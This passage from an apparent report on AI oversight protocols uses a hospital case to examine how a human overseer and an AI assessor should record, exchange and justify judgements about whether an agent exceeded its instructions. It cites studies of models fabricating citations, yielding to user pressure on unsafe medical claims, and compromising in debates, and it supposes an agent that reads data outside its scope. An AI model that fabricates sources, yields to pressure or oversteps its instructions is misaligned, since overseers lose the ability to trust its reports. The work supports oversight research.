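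Together, the forms already imply that the change ticket should not change the overseer's verdict, because its ratio of 4 is below the 6 that the overseer needs. They also imply that the out-of-scope read should change the AI assessor's verdict, because its ratio of 0.3 is below the assessor's threshold of 0.45. If the overseer changes verdict and the assessor does not, somebody has to explain why.

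Few overseers will be able to give a precise ratio, but a statement such as "I would let it continue if someone had approved access to that data" is good enough, because a colleague could later check whether the access was approved.

### Why it should help to commit first

Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment also tested commitment by having some students write down each answer before the lights showed them what the others had supposedly chosen. One group wrote on a sheet of paper that they would later throw away, while another signed the sheet and handed it in. Both groups went along with the wrong answers far less often than students who had written nothing, and the signature added little. A further group wrote on a pad that they wiped clean after every answer, which helped less. An overseer's form may therefore work even if nobody else sees it, as long as her assessment isn't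 erased.

The others were always wrong on the trials that counted, so the experiment shows only that commitment makes people less likely to change their judgments, not that they still change them when they should.

Forensic examiners have a different reason to write down their findings first. Knowing the expected answer can change what a person sees in the evidence. In 2004, FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Colleagues who checked the match knew an examiner had already made it, and they agreed. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later concluded that the examiners had partly reasoned backwards, finding features in the unclear print from Madrid because they had seen them in Mayfield's.

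The FBI changed its procedures in response. Under linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues set out in 2015, an examiner documents the trace from the crime scene before she sees the suspect's sample. She can revise her notes afterwards within limits, but she must mark any revisions as later changes.

Like a blurred print, the hospital's access log can be interpreted in more than one way. An overseer who already knows that the IT department approved the work may assume the out-of-scope read was a normal part of a migration and not record it. The AI assessor does not know about the read, so it cannot bring the read up in the discussion if she leaves it out.

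### When people answer before they see an AI's advice

Psychologists use the term "judge-adviser system", which Sniezek and Buckley used in 1995, for an arrangement in which one person decides and others only advise. Most experiments with AI advice now have this form. The idea of using it against overreliance owes much to Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Their paper, *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" measures, which make people think before they can take the easy answer. These included having people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and having them ask for it. In a task about choosing healthier food, the measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation straight away. But *To Trust or to Think* reported the measures together, as Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*,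 so the result can't show how much answering first contributed.

Kokje and colleagues tested such measures separately. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict alongside some pairs and had to press a key to see it for others. They pressed it for only 26.5% of those pairs. Having to press the key made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. They were somewhat more accurate when the AI was wrong, though that difference could have been chance. Overall accuracy barely changed.

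A later experiment with 86 people is closer to the protocol. For some pairs, participants answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. For other pairs, they saw the AI's verdict immediately or had no AI. Participants were more accurate with either kind of advice than with none, and accuracy did not clearly differ between the two kinds. The table converts the published percentages into mistakes per 1,000 pairs. The AI itself got 75 per 1,000 wrong.

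| Kind of mistake, per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown at once | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake independently, so saw no advice | 0 | 19 |
| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments that delaying advice reduces overreliance but also makes people reject more correct advice. In this experiment, accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice both became rarer as a share of all pairs. People who answered first still kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time when correct advice contradicted it. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice.

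On the 75 pairs that the AI got wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice ended up wrong on 28, compared with 21 for people who saw the advice at once. In the 19 mistakes that the first group shared with the AI, their first answer happened to match the AI's, so nothing prompted them to look again. An overseer and an AI assessor can likewise agree in their first assessments because both missed the same thing. Skipping the exchange whenever the two forms match would save time, but it would leave these shared mistakes undiscovered.

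Considerable overreliance also remains when people answer before seeing advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then received GPT-4o's advice, which the experimenters had arranged to be bad about as often as good, and answered again. Every group answered first, so the trial can show how much overreliance remained but not the effect of answering first.

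Among participants who received plain advice and disagreed with it on a logic question, 66% switched to the AI's answer when switching would have helped them, and 56% switched when it would not. The ratio of these rates, about 1.2, works as a likelihood ratio. Someone who knew only that a participant had switched would have learned almost nothing about whether the advice was good. This is a problem in oversight because colleagues may take an overseer's change of mind as a sign that she learned something.

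Bo and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a sentence reminding people to verify the advice. The second highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

| Advice on the logic questions | Switched when the advice would help | Switched when it would not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.2 |
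| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.6 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.4 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.5 |

Only the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio, and that improvement did not replicate in the task with jars of beans. Bo and colleagues also doubt that people would keep noticing the same reminder day after day. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one, so an overseer's increased confidence after talking to the assessor is weak evidence that the overseer is right.

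These participants were paid volunteers who could not ask the AI a follow-up question or look anything up, whereas an overseer can open the access log. The trial still suggests that giving an independent answer does little on its own to help people tell good advice from bad.

### Trials that randomised who went first

Everett and colleagues' trial is the most direct test because it assigned the order at random. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The 3-point gap between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. However, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

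That is evidence against recording first, but it is weaker than it seems. The AI in the answer-first group had read the doctor's diagnoses and often repeated them, so only the doctor's assessment was independent. The AI also scored at least as well alone as doctors did with its help, so anything that kept doctors from following it would tend to lower their scores. An overseer cannot assume that her assessor is better than she is, especially when the assessor is the system under review.

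Even so, the doctors who wrote down their own answers first did use the AI's advice. After they consulted it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Results from sleep medicine are more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared giving people AI help from the start with giving it as a quality check at the end, when they marked arousals (brief awakenings) in sleep recordings. Late help was much better for arousal counts, which doctors use in diagnosis. It improved on the AI's own performance by roughly four times as much as early help did, and reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. The timing made no clear overall difference to how well people marked individual arousals. Many participants still preferred to have the AI from the start, because it was quicker and made them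 more confident.

An organisation should expect its overseers to feel the same way, although answering first may add little time. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could have been due to chance. Excluding the doctors who departed from the instructions widened the difference to 92 seconds. At that rate, the dozen cases waiting for the hospital's overseer would take about 18 minutes longer.

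*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a third trial, which tested for a lasting benefit. In it, 552 US adults practised checking health claims. Some worked with an AI that gave its answer first, others with one that gave the evidence first, and the rest practised with sources. About a week later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and the slight difference between them favoured the answer-first group. The groups also differed in whether they committed to an initial answer and in the feedback they received, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of order. It provides no evidence that answering before the AI does will train overseers to manage without it.

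These trials do not show that recording first reliably produces better final answers. But they tested it where it was least likely to help, because both parties had the same evidence. The doctor and the AI read the same case, and the face-matchers and their AI looked at the same photographs. At the hospital, the overseer's evidence is the out-of-scope read, and the AI assessor's is the change ticket. If she starts from the assessor's 0.95, she may never look for the read, and then the two cannot discuss it. The reason to record first in oversight is to bring both pieces of evidence into the discussion, and a trial would have to give the two parties different evidence to test that.

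### When the first answer becomes an anchor

Someone who has written down an answer may cling to it. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had participants use other people's estimates to judge how many calories various foods contained. Some participants knew what the food was and could form their own view before they saw the estimates. Others did not know and had only the estimates to rely on, yet they were more accurate. They weighed the estimates evenly, whereas those with a prior opinion stuck too closely to it.

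The calorie task differs from the overseer's in two ways, so the result may not mean that she should suspend judgement until she has heard from the AI assessor. The participants had several estimates to combine, so giving up their own removed only one opinion among many, and they had no special knowledge of the food. The overseer has only one adviser, and she has read the access log. If she suspended judgement and took the only estimate on offer, she would arrive at 0.95 and let the agent run.

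There is some evidence that experts don't hold to their first estimates as tightly as this objection implies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, experts made an estimate, saw an AI's and then gave a final one. Across 560 assessments, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. They moved toward the AI's estimate whether it would improve their answer or make it worse, and they seemed to move further under time pressure. An overseer with a queue of cases may therefore be at more risk of relying too much on the assessor's number than on her own.

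Language models have a version of the same problem, but researchers can completely hide a model's first answer from it, which they can't do with people. In the latitude experiment, Kumaran and colleagues recorded a model's first answer and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then asked again, adding advice from a fictional second model. The prompt stated the adviser's answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the answer was replaced with "xx".

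Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it was shown its earlier answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. It never changed its answer when it was shown the earlier one and received no advice. Being shown its own answer also raised its confidence by about 0.21, although this gave it no new information.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and presented a wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. When they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model, it no longer favoured that answer, and changed it about as often as when no answer was visible (33.2% and 31.3%). The model therefore seems to favour an answer because the answer is its own.

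The same model, Gemma, was far too sensitive to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayesian updating would warrant, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. On a question with two options, advice from an adviser who is right 50% of the time carries no information (a likelihood ratio of 1). Yet when such an adviser disagreed, the model usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.77. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, switching makes sense only when the model's confidence is below 0.60, but Gemma usually switched at confidence levels up to 0.92.

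A model's tendency to stick to its first answer and its sensitivity to disagreement have opposite effects on its confidence in that answer. The table shows how far above or below the Bayesian figure each model's confidence ended up, on average.

| What the model saw | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, own answer hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| No advice, own answer shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
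| Opposing advice, own answer hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing advice, own answer shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

When the two Gemma models faced opposition and could see their own answer, the biases nearly cancelled. This was due more to luck than to good reasoning, and averages like these can hide errors in both directions. Seeing its own answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which changed it under opposition 83.8% of the time when it was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden. The more capable o1-preview behaved more like Gemma, changing its answer 36.2% of the time when it was visible and 81.8% when it was hidden, though Kumaran and colleagues could not measure its confidence.

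### Whether each party should see its own record

The overseer will remember her verdict without the form, so hiding it would only make her forget the details. She should keep it in view, preferably with the evidence and the entry on what would change her verdict at the top and the 0.60 at the bottom. During the exchange, she needs to keep the out-of-scope read in mind, but the 0.60 should change when she hears about the ticket.

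The AI assessor should also see its own record during the exchange, because the overseer will be disagreeing with it, and models that couldn't see their first answer lost too much confidence when faced with disagreement. The organisation should first test its assessor with the record shown and with it hidden, since showing it made so little difference for GPT-4o. The models Kumaran and colleagues tested are also well behind current ones, and their answers were single letters in response to trivia questions. A full record with reasons and evidence might make a model stick to its verdict more, or it might give the model a better basis for reasoning than the verdict itself.

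An assessor that can see its own verdict can't give a fresh estimate. If the overseer wants one after the two have exchanged evidence, she should open a new context that contains both items of evidence but neither verdict. This comes closest to the condition with no advice and no visible answer, in which Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been. In the hospital case, the new context would contain both the ticket and the out-of-scope read, and a well-calibrated assessor should answer about 0.86.

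## Setting the order, disclosure and length of the exchange

By 10:09 the hospital's overseer and the AI assessor have each locked a record without seeing the other's. The content, order and length of their exchange will determine whether they share the out-of-scope read and the change ticket or only argue over the figures 0.60 and 0.95.

### Delphi, the nominal group technique and IDEA

Panels of human experts have the same problem, because their members tend to give way to whoever is most senior or most insistent. The oldest of the methods for preventing this is Delphi, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963 and which came out of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, set out the classical version:

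1. Panellists who do not know who else is on the panel write down which issues matter.
2. A facilitator turns the issues into a questionnaire, and each panellist privately gives numerical estimates.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the estimates. Panellists outside that range may have to give an anonymous reason.
4. Everyone revises privately, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answers settle.
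5. The facilitator takes the average of the last estimates as the panel's answer.

In the nominal group technique, each member writes an estimate alone, the group discusses the estimates, and each member then writes a final estimate alone. The facilitator averages the final estimates. Rowe and Wright cite six comparisons of the technique's accuracy with Delphi's. The nominal group technique was more accurate in two, Delphi was more accurate in one, and the other three found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion gives too much weight to whoever is most talkative or eloquent.

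The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines the two. Experts investigate the question, give private estimates and compare these with other people's. A facilitator then has them discuss the differences and question each other's reasoning and evidence. Afterwards they make a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the results. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version for clinical trials in which experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, to guard against overconfidence.

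These methods have a fairly good record. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which Delphi was more accurate than ordinary group discussion, one in which it was less accurate and one tie. Compared with a simple average of estimates from people who did not interact, Delphi was more accurate twelve times, less accurate twice and tied twice. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people predicted 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef. When the answers were later checked, the second estimates, made after discussion, were better than the first. However, everyone took part in the discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

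### Evidence first, probabilities afterwards

People can improve their answers on a second try without any exchange. In the studies that Rowe and Wright review, panellists who saw only the panel's average did no better than people who answered again alone, and sometimes did worse. In their own 1996 experiment, one group saw averages, one saw other people's reasons without averages, and one saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their accuracy improved most. Rowe and Wright conclude that people change their answers less in response to information than to social pressure, but that the changes prompted by information are better.

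*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which people learned about each other's estimates but did not discuss them. 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, they saw nothing about the others' estimates, only the average, or every estimate. Seeing the average or every estimate made their own estimates converge but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

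The students may still have been right to listen. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their guesses are off by 20 and 30, but the average, 105, is off by only 5. If both adopt 105, each person becomes more accurate, though the group's average does not change. Lorenz and colleagues generalize this with a theorem that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. That matters to an overseer, whose single decision isn't averaged with anyone else's. But moving to the middle helps only if the truth is near the middle, and at the hospital the midpoint is 0.78 while the right answer is 0.86. Convergence also removes disagreement that would have given an outsider reason to be careful.

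People can also change their answers too little. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) had 252 people answer ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, then showed them answers and reasons from others, two-thirds of which contradicted theirs. Participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and the changes made them wrong about as often as right. Exchanging reasons did worse here than in the 1996 study. The reasons came from 30 other online volunteers, so they may have contained little worth learning, and participants could not partly revise a yes-or-no answer.

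For an overseer, it is probably best to open the two locked records in stages. The software first shows the overseer and the assessor each other's evidence and reasons at the same time. If the assessor's evidence came first, the overseer might spend her turn answering it and never get to the out-of-scope read. Each then privately writes a revised position before the software reveals the original verdicts and probabilities.

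Hiding the numbers only partly works, because a change ticket obviously supports letting the agent continue. A large gap between the numbers after the exchange also suggests that one party has evidence it has not mentioned, which is a reason to reveal them late instead of never.

### What teams of models do without such rules

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, set a speaking order for teams of four language models but assigned no roles. In the basic condition, they also gave no guidance on whose view to trust. Each model first answered alone. The models then stated their opinions in random order and held four rounds of discussion, even if they agreed early, with a new random order each round. Finally, each model answered individually, and the majority answer became the team's.

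The teams answered 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage they got right.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, best-informed member named | Strongest member alone | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (mixed subjects) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
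| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. This compares the second column with the demanding standard in the last, which is the score of a team that always recognised which member was right. Compared with the strongest single member, the teams were at most two points behind on four benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on mathematics. They also beat a vote without discussion on all five. Naming the best-informed member for each problem put the teams ahead of the strongest member on four benchmarks, but the researchers used the correct answers to identify that member, and an overseer doesn't have those answers.

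The stronger evidence against free discussion comes from ranking tasks. In one, four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, and only one had NASA's reasoning about the items. Working alone, that model had an average ranking error of about 15. When it worked with the three uninformed models, the team's error was about 25, even though the prompt named the expert and told the others to adopt its ranking unless they could justify a change. When all four models had NASA's reasoning, the team's error was about 16, so the loss came from unequal knowledge rather than from discussion itself.

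The transcripts suggest that teams fell short of their expert because they compromised instead of deferring. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list and explained why, and a teammate then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. These correlations don't establish cause. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is responsible, but they did not test this. Larger teams fell further behind their expert. The tendency to compromise also had a benefit, because it limited the damage done by a member instructed to sabotage the team.

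For the moon task, an automated search for better instructions resulted in the models being told to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The same instruction would not help at the hospital, where neither party is the expert.

A mock student election is closer to the hospital case, because each of the four models had facts about one candidate that the others lacked. Without guidance, the team's error was 66% higher than that of a single model with all the facts. Telling the models who had information on which candidate reduced the excess to 17%, and this remaining excess could be due to chance. The same kind of instruction helped much less in the other two ranking tasks, so it is not reliable. Still, opening an exchange with a list of who has seen what takes almost no effort.

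### Hiding who holds which view

When several overseers take part, the software should replace names with labels. This isn't needed when one overseer talks to one assessor, because there are no identities to hide. Delphi keeps panellists anonymous so that they can judge an idea without knowing its author's status, and can change their minds without losing face. Hemming and colleagues' participants chose code names. With labels, a junior analyst at the hospital could dispute a reading of the ticket without knowing that it came from the head of IT.

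Anonymity does not remove all the pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, argue that panellists may treat a confident tone as a sign of status, even though it is a poor guide to expertise, and that an apparent consensus strongly influences people. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* likewise reports substantial social influence in an experiment where participants saw only a summary of each other's answers. The software should therefore also hide how many overseers are on each side until everyone has written a final position.

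It should never hide where the evidence came from. If the agent under review filed the change ticket itself, everybody needs to know that.

### How many rounds

Rowe and Wright recommend about three rounds of Delphi, which means about two exchanges, since the first round is the initial estimate. In one study they cite, accuracy improved up to the fourth round and then levelled off. In another, it peaked at the third round and then fell.

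Experiments on models mostly point the same way. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested debates between two models, a setup that resembles the overseer's situation. It tried one to five rounds and found that final accuracy was highest, at 79.7%, with a single round. In longer debates, one model sometimes got stuck in a loop. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as rounds increased, while adding more models usually helped. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites some work in which complex tasks benefited from several rounds, but notes that many studies stop at three or four.

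*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares models that debated with models that checked their own work alone. On a set of arithmetic problems, copies of the model Ministral debated in groups of ten. Checking alone solved 100 problems that debate got wrong, 5.9 times as many as the reverse. In 56 of those 100, most of the ten copies had been right in the first round of the debate. The two other models also did better alone, but by smaller ratios of 1.6 and 1.3. *Who Convinced Whom* (2026) found that three rounds of debate improved accuracy only a little and made models more likely to be unanimously wrong than reflecting alone did. Over twelve rounds, the models' votes also became less independent.

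In most of these debates, every model had the same question and no private evidence, so they could exchange only arguments. An overseer and an assessor who have looked at different files gain more from the first round because they can also share evidence. After that, they mostly have only arguments left to exchange, and models also tend to give in as the number of turns grows. A sensible limit is one round to exchange evidence and one to ask questions about it, with a third only if somebody has found something new.

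### One round of evidence and five of assertion

At the hospital, the first round takes two messages. The overseer reports the out-of-scope read, and the AI assessor reports the change ticket. After each adjusts for the other's evidence, both estimates are 0.86, below the 0.90 needed to continue, so the agent stops. In a second round, the overseer could ask whether the ticket authorises the read, since a yes would justify continuing.

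Now suppose neither mentions any evidence. In each of five rounds, the assessor says the agent is very probably within its instructions and gives a probability of 0.95. The overseer disagrees each time but still moves a third of the remaining distance toward 0.95.

| Round | Overseer | AI assessor | Decision on the overseer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.95 | Stop |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.95 | Stop |
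| 2 | 0.79 | 0.95 | Stop |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Stop |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.95 | Stop |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.95 | Continue |

Her odds have risen from 1.5:1 to about 9.4:1, though no single step looks alarming and she has learned nothing about the ticket. Even two perfect reasoners would have gained nothing from the repetitions, because they could infer each other's evidence from the first pair of numbers.

A limit of three rounds would have stopped this overseer at 0.85, close to the right answer, but only by luck. If she had moved half the remaining distance each round, she would have reached 0.906 in the third. A round limit reduces the damage from pressure, but it can't replace the requirement to exchange evidence.

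### Which messages to exclude, and who enforces it

The rules should exclude any message that only repeats a claim, appeals to emotion or appeals to rank, such as "As I have said, the agent is fine", "I'm tired of going over this" or "I have run this department for ten years". "I have run forty of these migrations and none of them read that table" is a harder case because it mentions the speaker's experience, but the rules should allow it because a colleague could check it against the logs.

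In Delphi and IDEA, a human facilitator controls the exchange. Few organisations could spare a facilitator for every case, but software can do much of the facilitator's job. It can make the sender label each message as new evidence, a question about evidence or a correction. It can also cap the length. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters.

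A separate model can check whether a message fits its label and return it to the sender if it does not. The overseer should not judge her own messages, so a colleague should settle disputes about what the model blocked. Delphi and IDEA got their good results with human facilitators, so those results do not show that a model would do the job well. The software should therefore keep the blocked messages so that someone can check later whether the model blocked evidence.

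### A private final position and no duty to agree

After the last round, each party writes a final position before seeing the other's, as in the nominal group technique and IDEA. Models may need this privacy as much as people do, since most of the models Bito and colleagues tested gave in to other voters more often when the ballot was named. The positions stay private only until both are in, and the overseer's then has her name on it because she is accountable for the decision.

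The two final positions do not have to match. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, an IDEA exercise on military uses of AI, had its participants agree on what technical terms meant but did not ask them to agree on scores. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. If the hospital's assessor ends at 0.95 on the grounds that the ticket covers the read, and the overseer ends at 0.86 because she doubts that it does, their reasons show that somebody needs to check what the ticket covers.

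### Signs that an exchange is failing

Each of the following is a good reason to stop the exchange and go back to the locked records and the evidence, though none proves that anyone gave way under pressure.

- A position changes in a round that brought no new evidence and corrected no error.
- The two probabilities meet near their midpoint.
- Both parties become more confident while the list of evidence stays the same.
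- Something in a first record, such as the out-of-scope read, drops out of the discussion without anyone having explained it.
- The same claim keeps returning in new words, or the replies get longer after the evidence has run out.
- Several overseers all move towards the most senior or most confident of them.
- Strong new evidence arrives and nobody moves at all.

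## Requiring cited evidence for each change of position

An overseer's new probability does not show whether she learned something or gave way, so the protocol attaches a condition to every change.

A party that changes its probability or verdict must name what prompted the change, either a new item, such as a document, log line or test result, or an error it found in its earlier reasoning. It must also state which conclusion the item supports and how strongly. Someone who did not propose the item then opens the source to confirm that it exists and supports the claim. The change counts towards the decision only as far as the evidence warrants, and the rest is recorded as unsupported.

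At the hospital, each party reads the evidence the other proposed, so the overseer opens the ticket and the AI assessor reads the log lines. A 2007 directive set a weaker version of the same rule for American intelligence analysts. As the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), it asked analysts to keep their analysis consistent over time or to point out and explain any changes.

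### How far the ticket can move the overseer

A cited item of evidence can justify multiplying the earlier odds by no more than the item's likelihood ratio. The ticket, with a ratio of about 4, therefore supports the overseer's move from 0.60 to 0.86. If she cites only the ticket but writes 0.95, which would take a ratio of about 13, only the move to 0.86 counts.

The overseer corrects an error by removing the wrong ratio from her odds. Suppose she rechecks the access log and finds that a different program read the out-of-scope data. She divides her odds by 0.3, which takes them from 1.5 to 1 back to 5 to 1, and the ticket then raises them to 20 to 1. The evidence now fully supports her move to 0.95, provided the AI assessor reads the same log line and agrees.

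The parties may also dispute how strong the ticket is as evidence. Its ratio of 4 assumes that a ticket exists for 40% of agents acting within their instructions and 10% of those acting outside them. The table keeps the 40% fixed and varies the 10%.

| Agents outside their instructions that have a ticket | Ticket's ratio | Overseer's supported odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
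| 20% | 2 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Stop |
| 10% | 4 | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | Stop |
| 5% | 8 | 12 to 1 | 0.92 | Continue |
| 3% | 13.3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | Continue |

A dispute between ratios of 2 and 4 isn't worth having, because the agent stops either way. A dispute between 4 and 8 could change the decision, and past cases might settle it by showing how often agents that broke their instructions had a ticket. If nobody can find out and 5% and 20% seem equally likely, the overseer should average the frequencies rather than the ratios. The average is 12.5%, which gives a ratio of 3.2 and a probability of 0.83, so the agent stops.

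An overseer who wants the discussion to end can cheat by claiming that the evidence has a ratio of at least 6, because she can see on her own form that this is what she would need. Whoever opens the ticket should therefore write down the two frequencies before anyone works out what they imply, and preferably without having seen the required ratio. Overseers who find frequencies unnatural can use a scale that the organisation has fixed in advance, such as 2 for weak evidence, 4 for moderate and 10 for strong.

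### Counting each item once

The software should number the items of evidence and let each party use each number once. This rule is easy to apply when two people cite the same ticket, but harder when one fact appears in two documents.

How much the second item adds depends on how probable it would be for someone who already knew the first. If the ticketing system sends a confirmation email for every ticket, the email was certain to exist whether or not the agent was within its instructions, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds nothing. A phone call to the database administrator can add evidence because she might deny having asked for the account. Suppose that in cases with a ticket, administrators confirm such a request 60% of the time when the agent is within its instructions and 20% of the time when it is not. Her confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the overseer's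 odds from 6 to 1 to 18 to 1, a probability of about 0.95, and the agent may continue.

The AI assessor's 0.95 is not a further item either, because it adds only the ticket to the odds that both parties started from.

### Why somebody has to open the source

Asking a model for sources can lead it to make them up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open-weight models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been further trained to act as assistants. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the further-trained models than in the base models. Part of that difference may come from asking for a longer answer, but after controlling for length it was still 12.6 or 28.4 points, depending on how Naboulsi processed the data.

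An assessor with the case file in front of it should fabricate less than a model answering from memory. But Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which search a database before they answer. Letting a model give no source may not be enough, since the models in the experiment almost never took that option.

Checking that a reference looks right will not catch every invented one. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references that look correct because they pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published, or recombine the surnames of real researchers in the field. Specialists miss these too. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that the company GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in published papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The hospital's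 equivalent would be a correctly formatted ticket number with a real manager's name, for an approval that was never given.

A citation that nobody opens can also distort a model's judgement. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with a real citation, an invented one or none. Each citation gave only an author, a venue and a year. Adding an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate by between 3 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Real citations often raised it by a similar amount. For GPT 5.4 mini, the increase was 19.6 points with an invented citation and 15.6 with a real one.

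Deference to authority doesn't explain the results for false claims. In three models, including GPT 5.4 mini, an invented citation reduced errors on false claims. These models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim that came with a citation, whether the claim was true or false. Some caution was reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. Other models made slightly more errors on false claims. An overseer can't predict whether a bare reference will make her assessor more or less likely to accept a claim, so the software should give the assessor the ticket itself, not just its number.

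### When a user only claims to have sources

In *MedPRESS* (2026), Joy and Farhan tested a weaker kind of citation, one that gives the model nothing to check. They wrote 600 five-turn conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief, for example that a charred-looking burn can wait if it doesn't hurt much. A physician checked the safe answer in every case. On the fourth turn, the user mentions articles, videos, posts or online explanations but never shows one.

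Joy and Farhan ran the conversations on 20 model configurations with four prompts, for a total of 48,000. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the unsafe belief. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, covers only conversations in which the model had not yet agreed.

| Turn | What the user adds | Replies that agreed | Models still holding out that gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
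| 1 | The question | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2 | Personal experience | 58.5% | 57% |
| 3 | What friends and family think | 39.0% | 17% |
| 4 | Claimed outside material | 73.4% | 44% |
| 5 | A demand for agreement | 75.7% | 31% |

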